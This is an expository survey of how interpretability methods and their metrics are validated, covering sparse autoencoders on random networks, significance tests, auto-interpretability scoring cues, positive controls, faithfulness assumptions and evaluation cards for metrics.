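Heap and colleagues picked 100 random features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score them. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained model, and much better than those of the control. This result held across model sizes and layers, and measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations showed a similar pattern. The scores came mainly from fuzzing, but detection gave similar results, as did repeating the experiment for two of the models with ten times as much training data.

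### What an untrained model contains

The control helps explain these scores. In every version except the control, a token enters the model as the same vector each time. Random weights transform this vector but don't erase it, so an SAE can find a direction that is active whenever "Stark" occurs.

The example features that Heap and colleagues show for the largest model fit this explanation. Each of the nine features from the random versions responds to a single token, such as "Stark", "small" or "tasks". One of the trained model's features responds to both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

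To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most activating texts. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. In the trained models it rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

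High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the control's features also had high entropy and their descriptions scored badly. The two measures are more informative together. In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. In the trained version, some features had both high entropy and a high score, which the average score alone does not show. These features responded to many different tokens, and their descriptions still fitted.

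Random networks may also preserve or create the sparse structure that SAEs look for. Suppose that a vector of activations is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of features, mostly zero, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

A random network can preserve the sparse features in its input while changing their directions. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU units. SAEs could represent inputs with sparse structure much more sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference was small after the network had transformed both. This suggests that the random network made the noise look sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparse features matters more in language models.

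### Two readings of the similar scores

On one reading, the SAE correctly describes a random network. "Active on the token Stark" is a true statement about such a feature and deserves a high score. On the other reading, the score does not measure what training adds. Both readings can be true, since a score can be accurate for every feature without measuring this.

Neither reading implies that SAEs give the same explanation for any model. The 2018 test compared explanations before and after randomisation, but Heap and colleagues mostly compared the explanations' scores. Two models can have entirely different features with the same average score, just as the gradient in the two-feature example correctly explained both the old and the new weights. The entropy results show that the features do differ.

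The evidence against the average score as a measure of SAE quality is stronger. In one comparison, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately than their standard SAEs, but its features got similar scores. The score is still sensitive to some differences between SAEs, since those trained on only a million tokens scored much worse in the later layers.

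Researchers raised similar points about the first version of the study in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One explained that single-token features are the easiest to score, because a language model can easily check whether a token occurs. Another recalled that Anthropic had tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Anthropic's researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. They reached this conclusion by reading the features themselves, but an SAE often has tens of thousands of features, which is why people use automatic scores.

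Heap and colleagues changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for the 2026 ICLR conference. In the first version, they suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learnt. They now make a narrower claim about metrics, which fits their evidence better, and state explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs capture no more from trained models than from random ones.

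### Probes on 100 random models

Heap and colleagues judged similarity mostly by comparing curves and averages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test for such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

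For a neural network, the test replaces the weights at random B times, applies the same interpretability method to every version, and computes

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random models match the trained model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Researchers often take an accurate probe as evidence that the network represents the property. In the three experiments, each with 100 random models, the results were much weaker than a comparison with guessing would suggest:

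- **Sentiment:** probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random models.
- **Parts of speech:** only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random models.
- **Geography:** probes had to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The random versions kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the last layers they were clearly better than the random ones.

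Information about the words survives random layers, as it did with the SAEs. A probe that can detect the word "superb" can often guess that a review is positive, even if the network has never learnt what the word means. The geography test also shows why it matters which weights one randomises. Randomising only the layers after the embeddings tests what those layers add, while randomising every weight tests what all of training adds.

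The sentiment result does not prove that BERT fails to represent sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random models grew in the later layers. With only 100 random models, the test also cannot produce a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, so no result could be significant. The test would need at least 239 random models to reach that threshold.

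*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes beating a random network as a low bar, and gives an example of two explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that includes only A reproduces every output, as does one that includes only B, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Telling them apart from the full explanation requires an intervention, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

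### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised the method. They cite Heap and colleagues' result as evidence that SAEs find "spurious features", which goes further than the revised version of that study does. Their own experiments use three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
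- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random values and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature, stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and SAEs with 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues evaluated the SAEs in four ways. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. Interpretability is a detection score, based on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news article. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for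 one word with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

The table gives three of the measures for one common SAE design. Korznikov and colleagues drew the "matched" decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
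|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline score is the best for that measure, and comes from the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and causal editing and from the matched frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline comes that close on all three.

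Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also overstates many of the results. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three runs each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

The editing scores need their own baseline, which is 0.5. Each score is the average of two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and an edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoders achieve only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. In layer 19 of the same model, all the SAEs, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because editing hardly worked with any of them.

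The probing result is more worrying for users of SAEs. Guessing scores 0.5, so the matched frozen decoder achieves almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any given concept by chance. As in the salmon problem, choosing the best of many features makes a good result likely even if none of them represents the concept.

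### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random baseline. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Its new position can be

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction),

so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature of the model. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning.

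Korznikov and colleagues argue that the decoder's directions have too little room to move from their random starting points. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, so the decoder almost certainly can't contain that feature's exact direction. This is correct, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature may still be useful for reconstruction and editing.

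They also tried stricter limits on the soft-frozen decoder. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets its directions turn at most 18 degrees from their random start, explained variance was 0.691, probing accuracy 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. They stress how little probing accuracy and the editing score fell. But the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start reached only 0.430 in explained variance and 0.562 in editing. Even this small turn therefore makes a large difference, which suggests that the soft-frozen decoder does well on explained variance and editing because of what it learns.

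The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature. The encoder determines that, so the decoder is the wrong part to freeze when testing interpretability. Both kinds of frozen-decoder baseline leave the encoder free to learn, which makes a high score less surprising. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test. That baseline did not match the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Some of those features still had sensible descriptions, which is a good reason not to trust a few well-chosen examples.

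The soft-frozen baseline was meant to test the "lazy training" hypothesis that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations with only small changes to their random starting directions. In one run, most directions had barely moved after 5% of the training, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that the directions may just need longer. For a small network trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the training data, while a measure of the directions' reproducibility kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 2.44 times the value for random directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly finds that with limited computing power, an SAE can seem fully trained by its reconstruction error while its directions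 are hardly more reproducible than random ones.

These results support Korznikov and colleagues' warning about using reconstruction as evidence, but they weaken the case that SAEs always stay close to their random initialization.

### Recovering synthetic features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and produced each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They set the SAEs' total number of features and number of active features to the correct values, and counted a true feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

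When all features were equally common, two popular SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.67, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the designs reached an explained variance of 0.71 and recovered 297 (9%) and 225 (7%) of the features. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

An SAE can achieve good reconstruction without the right features because 3,200 random directions cover 100 dimensions fairly well. The direction closest to any given vector has a cosine of about a third with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 11% of its squared length. Twenty such steps would leave about a tenth of the squared length, so an SAE can in principle do well with 20 wrong features.

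The 9% result for unequal frequencies is less damaging than it seems. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE that finds them has captured much of what happens in the data. It still misses the rare features, which may be the ones a user wants to find, for instance when checking a model for unusual behaviour.

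The revised paper adds a fourth design, TopK, which recovered more of the synthetic features than the other three, so the task is not impossible. But this advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK as they had to the other designs.

Korznikov and colleagues have also made their conclusion more modest. Their first abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised paper, they call the results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend the baselines as a minimum standard. Clearly beating these baselines is better evidence for a new SAE design than a high score alone.

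### Scoring without the explanation

A score can also be high even when the explanation contributes nothing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this by scoring items with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text. Any information these rules use must come from how the software builds the test.

Chen's main example is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. A typical test of a GPT-2 feature contains 20 short texts that activate it and 5 that do not. The software marks tokens as follows:

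1. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
2. It counts all the active tokens in the activating texts, including the weak ones, and rounds the average up to a whole number n.
3. In each text that does not activate the feature, it marks n tokens at random.

The number of marks reveals the answer because step 2 includes weakly active tokens and step 1 does not. If a feature is active on four tokens per text but only two of them reach the 30% level, the activating texts have two marks and the others have four. Across the stored tests, the activating texts averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6.

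A rule that answers "no" when a text has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838, and guessing gives 0.5. Every non-activating text has n marks, so the rule is wrong only for the roughly 6% of activating texts that also have n marks.

The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies the value of n. A version that doesn't use n answers "no" for the texts with the most marks in each test. This version scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen had fixed the rule and registered the analysis in advance. The comparison was inconclusive on a smaller set of tests for a Gemma model.

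The way texts are cut or ordered can also reveal where a neuron is active. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts so that the highest activation is usually in the middle, and predicting activity only on the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.732. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL neurons, the five most activating texts come first in each file. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this cue.

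van der Ben and colleagues' repeatability study could not have revealed such a cue, because a cue that is present under every setting adds no variation to the scores.

### Whether the cues change the rankings

A rule that beats the language models does not prove that they use the same cue. To test this for fuzzing, Chen built new items in which the number and position of the marks were unrelated to the answer. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scoring models, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently been using the text. Heap and colleagues also used fuzzing, and their control's features scored badly, which would be surprising if the scoring model had relied mainly on the marks.

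Another scoring model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position of the marks. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, while Llama accepted them about 4 points less often. Texts with an unmarked middle token may also be harder to judge, but then Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

Chen tested simulation with a shuffled control, which gives each feature another feature's description. If the score depends on the explanation, shuffling should bring it close to zero. Chen cut new texts at random positions, so that the highest activation could be anywhere, and scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, while the rule that predicts activity in the middle scored 0.003.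 An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Simulation can therefore measure something about the explanation when the test items are well built.

Published rankings of features or SAEs may still be right even if the scores behind them are too high, because a cue that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the order. Jev's feature scores on the original texts and on the newly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.732, so the order was largely preserved. A published comparison of two Gemma SAEs had found that the larger one's fuzzing score was 0.03 higher. The counting rule did slightly better on the smaller SAE, so the cue could not have produced this difference. Removing the cue changed the difference by only 0.004.

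This evidence covers few cases, and Chen does not claim that the rankings are right. The test for harm to the feature rankings used one scoring model and 49 features of a single SAE, and it was not sensitive. When Chen added a position cue to half of the features in a similar set, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts.

Chen recommends reporting every auto-interpretability score alongside the best score a rule can reach without using the explanation. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it beats that rule on the same items and falls to the rule's level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. By this standard, the score of 0.838 on Neuronpedia is not evidence that the descriptions are good, although they may be.

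## Deciding whether the method or the metric is at fault

When an explanation gets a bad score, either the method that produced it or the metric that scored it may be at fault. The score is evidence against the method only if the metric works. But researchers usually test a metric on the output of explanation methods, and for an ordinary network nobody knows how good that output is. Chen's rule compares each score with the best score possible without the explanation. This identifies good scores that mean little, but it does not help explain bad ones.

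Heap and colleagues had to decide whether the method or the metrics were at fault for their SAE scores. They first blamed the method, but blamed the metrics instead when they revised their paper.

### Four combinations

Suppose for simplicity that a method is either sound, meaning its explanations are usually correct, or unsound. Likewise, a metric is sound if it usually gives better explanations better scores, and unsound otherwise. The last two columns of the table are for the example that follows.

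| Method | Metric | What to expect | Chance before a bad score | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | A good score, which falls if someone damages the explanation | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Unsound | Sound | A bad score, while a known correct explanation scores well | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Sound | Unsound | A good or a bad score, and a known correct explanation may score badly too | 0.28 | 0.37 |
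| Unsound | Unsound | A good or a bad score, and probably a good one if the two share a bias | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A bad score probably means that the explanation method, the metric, or both are at fault. To tell whether only the method or only the metric is at fault, one has to score something other than the explanation in question, such as an explanation known to be correct.

### A worked example

Let the prior chance that the method is sound be 0.7 and the chance that the metric is sound be 0.6, independently of each other. A sound metric fails a sound method 5% of the time and an unsound method 90% of the time. An unsound metric fails either kind half the time. The chances of a failure are then:

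- for a sound method: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23
- for an unsound method: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is unsound after a failure is

(0.3 × 0.74)/(0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.23) = 0.58.

The failure raises the probability that the method is unsound from 0.30 to only slightly above one half. It also raises the probability that the metric is unsound from 0.40 to 0.52. If a metric check first raises the probability that the metric is sound from 0.60 to 0.95, the same failure raises the probability that the method is unsound to 0.84.

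The check must be demanding to raise trust in the metric that far. If sound metrics pass it 95% of the time, unsound ones must pass no more than about 7.5% of the time. If half of all unsound metrics passed, a pass would raise trust in the metric to 0.74, and the probability that the method is unsound would then be 0.67.

A second metric can also help. If it is as reliable as the first, has unrelated faults and also fails the method, the probability that the method is at fault rises from 0.58 to 0.82. If it has the same faults and always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 0.58. If one metric fails the method and the other passes it, the probability is 0.32, almost where it started. Conflicting results are therefore weak evidence about the methods. This applies to the conflicting rankings that Tomsett and colleagues found, and to guided backpropagation's good result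 in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test and bad result under randomisation.

The example also shows the problem with validating a metric on a popular method. A good score raises the probability that the metric is sound from 0.60 to 0.68, but only because we already expected the method to be sound. If we then use our increased trust in the metric to treat the same score as stronger evidence for the method, we count one result twice.

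### Whether anyone can verify a score

Hedström and colleagues argue that the difficulty is one of principle. People can verify a model's prediction by checking it against a label, but they cannot verify an explanation this way because it has no label. Since the metric takes this unverifiable explanation as its input, Hedström and colleagues conclude that the score is unverifiable too. On this view, one can test whether a metric is reliable but not whether it is valid.

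If nobody knows how good a saliency map is, nobody can say whether 0.8 is the right score for it. But researchers can still test the metric on explanations known to be right or wrong before using it on others, just as a cook can test a thermometer in ice water and boiling water before using it on a roast.

The argument would also rule out estimating a classifier's error rate from labelled photographs, which people reasonably do even though its prediction for a new, unlabelled photograph is unverifiable in the same sense. Labelled photographs often resemble the new ones, however, while networks with known correct explanations are usually simpler than the networks people want explained. This difference makes a metric's validity uncertain but still testable, and a metric can be useful even if we aren't certain it is sound, as the figure of 0.95 in the example shows.

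Another worry is that any check on a metric can be faulty, so each check needs another, without end. Even MetaQuantus needed a check, because its overall score can rank a metric that ignores its inputs above a real metric.

The measure used to validate a metric may be no better established than the metric itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes a case from the evaluation of computer-written text, where language models now often replace human judges. Researchers have mostly validated these models by showing that their ratings correlate with human ratings, but the human ratings may not be valid either. For SummEval, a common benchmark for summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. One study gave its language model a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked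 for either a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. A high correlation between the human and model ratings would not show what either set of ratings measured.

The regress does no harm if it ends in something better known than the metric. Constructed cases can provide this if the model really uses the intended feature or fact. Sometimes arithmetic is enough. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives an example from a research programme on how language models decide to refuse requests. A calculation split a signal for refusal in the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct into contributions from the model's parts. These should have added up to the whole signal, but they came to 3.05 times as much because the calculation left out a step in which this model rescales each part's output. Including the step brought the ratio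 to 0.9999.

The original check had missed the error because it required only a ratio of at least 0.90. Even without knowing the right explanation, we can see that the parts can't add up to three times the whole, but a correct total does not prove that each part is right.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the researcher knows that the signal is present, so a working instrument must detect it. Reblitz-Richardson used one when testing whether a model's decision to refuse draws on its representation of moral content. Here, a direction is the difference between the model's average activations in two conditions, such as refusing and complying. Three such directions for moral content span a small subspace, and the instrument measures the fraction of another direction's length that lies within it.

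The positive control held out each moral direction in turn. These directions should have lain largely within the subspace, but at the token just before OLMo's reply they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. That is below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. A low score for the refusal direction at this token would therefore not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral content, because known moral directions scored low there too.

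The cause was a lack of dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the activations' main axes. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. At the token before the reply, PR was 14.7. A random direction in that many dimensions typically has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in any three-dimensional subspace, so even an unrelated direction gets a substantial score. With a PR of 40, roughly what OLMo had in the text of the request, the typical value would be 0.27.

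The paper slightly overstates the result when it describes the moral directions as scoring below random ones. The reference of 0.557 is a high percentile of the random directions' scores, which are typically about 0.45, so the moral directions looked like ordinary random directions. This is still enough to disqualify the instrument at that token.

A control can also show that the method is not at fault. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations for one request with those for another had erratic effects on the model's tendency to refuse, which suggested that the procedure was broken. But the same replacement shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, so the procedure worked. The model was already refusing between 83% and 100% of these requests, which left little room for its refusals to change.

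All of this comes from one research programme, which established each failure on only one or two of its four models. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the list includes only the failures someone caught, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies positive controls to SAE features. The researchers labelled each feature with the next word or word fragment most strongly associated with it. The association test rejected all 16 fake features they tried. They then removed each real feature's contribution from the language model and checked whether this harmed predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 strongly associated features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

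The other 55% of features may be mislabelled, or the removal test may have missed real effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions chosen because they should strongly affect the labelled word. In the two settings with the smaller Pythia-160M model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features. If the features' effects were as easy to detect, about 0.40/0.90 = 44% of the features would have such an effect, so missed effects would account for few of the failures. But the control directions were probably easier to detect. When the researchers activated features where they were normally silent, instead of removing them, the results supported 65% of them across all settings. In the two settings with the larger Pythia-410M model, removing the control directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

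Passing a positive control is also not enough if there are too few data. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), from research on emotion in sound, reports a physiological measurement that showed no effect in individual people even though its positive controls worked. With 30 trials per person, it could not have detected an effect of any plausible size. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes that, in research on models' explanations of themselves, a positive result must pass a control for specificity before it can support a causal claim, and a negative result means only "not established".

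### Success in use

One could avoid the regress by asking whether explanations are useful. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose using them to repair known faults in a model, find hidden ones and predict future ones. They cite Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on programming data, as a success. Strengthening its features for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, improved a language model's performance on examples that needed them. Their example of a failure is a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found with chat data, which did not carry over to ordinary web text.

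Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though neither kind reflects how the model reached its answer. They conclude that users' performance measures how well the plausibility of explanations correlates with the model's accuracy.

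Better evidence comes from a prediction about how the model handles new kinds of input, if that prediction would probably fail were the explanation wrong. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model trained on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and predictions based on either description would come true on similar texts. Only texts about female doctors or men in other jobs would show which description is right.

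### Whether faithfulness is one property

So far, each metric has been either right or wrong about faithfulness. But the word may cover several properties, in which case a method can fail a metric without either being at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg found three different assumptions behind the tests in use:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
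- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They do not endorse all three assumptions, and there are clear exceptions. Zaman and Srivastava's pairs of edited models should give the same answer for different reasons, which violates the model assumption. In the review example, the effect of "superb" depends on whether "excellent" is also present, so the linearity assumption fails.

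Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough will find an input where it is wrong. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. Calling methods "sound" or "unsound", as the example above does, is therefore a considerable simplification.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show mathematically why a method can answer one question correctly and be useless for another. They study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, when a model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.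 Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different sets of other features.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a value of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, so this value doesn't help someone decide whether to increase the feature. The gradient, which is 1 for f and −1 for g, does help with that decision, but it doesn't measure how far the output is from its baseline value.

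The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a user relies on one feature's importance value to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. For complete and linear methods and a sufficiently flexible class of models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed minimum probability of recognising one of the two behaviours when it is the true one, and specificity is the same probability for the other behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

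This result covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well importance values predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid it.

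Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, one can try random values of that feature. If each value has at least a 10% chance of revealing a response, 22 tries will find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Groups of features require far more evaluations. In their example with ten pixels, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000.

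A metric based on small changes to x would fail the value of 1 for g, and one that replaced x with the baseline would pass it. Each result would be correct for what that metric measures. This supports the view of Shanklin and colleagues that faithfulness is a single requirement that is incompletely specified. They give three reasons why metrics may disagree: researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness, they may have made the same concept precise in different ways, or they may be measuring the same precise quantity with different errors. It makes sense to look for the faulty metric only in the last case.

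They think an explanation's use should determine its claim. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, which has to give the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and naming the factors with the largest shares. This comparison has some support in the official guidance, which has similar examples that compare an applicant with the average of those who barely passed.

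But the notices are also meant to help people improve their applications. The Wells Fargo method is complete and linear, so the result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies if the model is flexible enough. The factor with the largest contribution may then be one that the applicant would gain nothing by changing slightly.

Scores for language models' written reasoning have the same ambiguity. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 pieces of reasoning in which a hint had influenced the answer. The classifiers labeled between 69.7% and 82.6% of them faithful and ranked some models differently. One classifier looked only for words that mention the hint. Reasoning can mention a hint without stating that it affected the answer, so the classifiers may have been measuring different things, as the paper argues, as well as making different errors.

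### An order for the checks

Evaluators can avoid choosing a metric for the ranking it produces by starting with the question and testing the metric before they compare methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) follows this order. Its first three experiments test whether the proposed metric responds to the content of explanations, whether it behaves as its theory predicts, and whether score differences come from the explanations rather than the procedure around them. The paper then compares four explanation methods.

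Combined with the other studies, this suggests the following steps:

1. State what the explanation should tell its user, for example which feature to change or what distinguishes this input from a typical one. Choose a metric that tests this claim.
2. Randomise the parts of the model on which the explanation should depend. Reject the method for this purpose if its output stays the same when a correct explanation would have to change.
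3. Score explanations that are known to be wrong, such as shuffled or random ones, and at least one that is known to be right. If the metric cannot separate them, repair or replace it.
4. Repeat the scoring with new random draws and with other defensible settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices for explanations of a model's internal circuits.
5. Calculate the smallest difference that the amount of data could reveal.
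6. Compare the methods with each other and with a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a significance test for this.
7. If a method fails, score a known correct explanation under the same conditions. If that fails too, suspect the metric. If it scores well, suspect the method.
8. Use the surviving explanation to predict what a new intervention will do to the model.

The second step comes early because it takes little effort. The third is often the hardest, since a known correct explanation may exist only for a simpler model. In that case, a failure in the seventh step suggests that the method is at fault but does not prove it.

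### Evaluation cards

These checks are of little use to others if nobody reports them. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of explanation metrics published between 2021 and 2025. They found that papers often introduce metrics without naming the property they measure, the conditions under which they are valid or how stable they are. They propose that every paper with a new metric include a standard card, modelled on the "model cards" that describe trained models. It has four sections:

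- **Identity:** the metric's name, the property it should measure, and whether the evidence comes from calculations, ordinary users or experts at work.
- **Scope and context:** the models, data and explanations it has been used on, and its assumptions.
- **Implementation and validation:** the code, the results of stability tests, known failures, and ways in which a method could get a better score without giving better explanations.
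- **Relationships and limitations:** how the metric compares with others, which property takes priority if they disagree, and when not to use it.

Authors could fill in a card in an appendix, and a language model could draft the factual entries. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting at specialist workshops and later having reviewers check the cards. They acknowledge that a card cannot settle which properties explanations should have.

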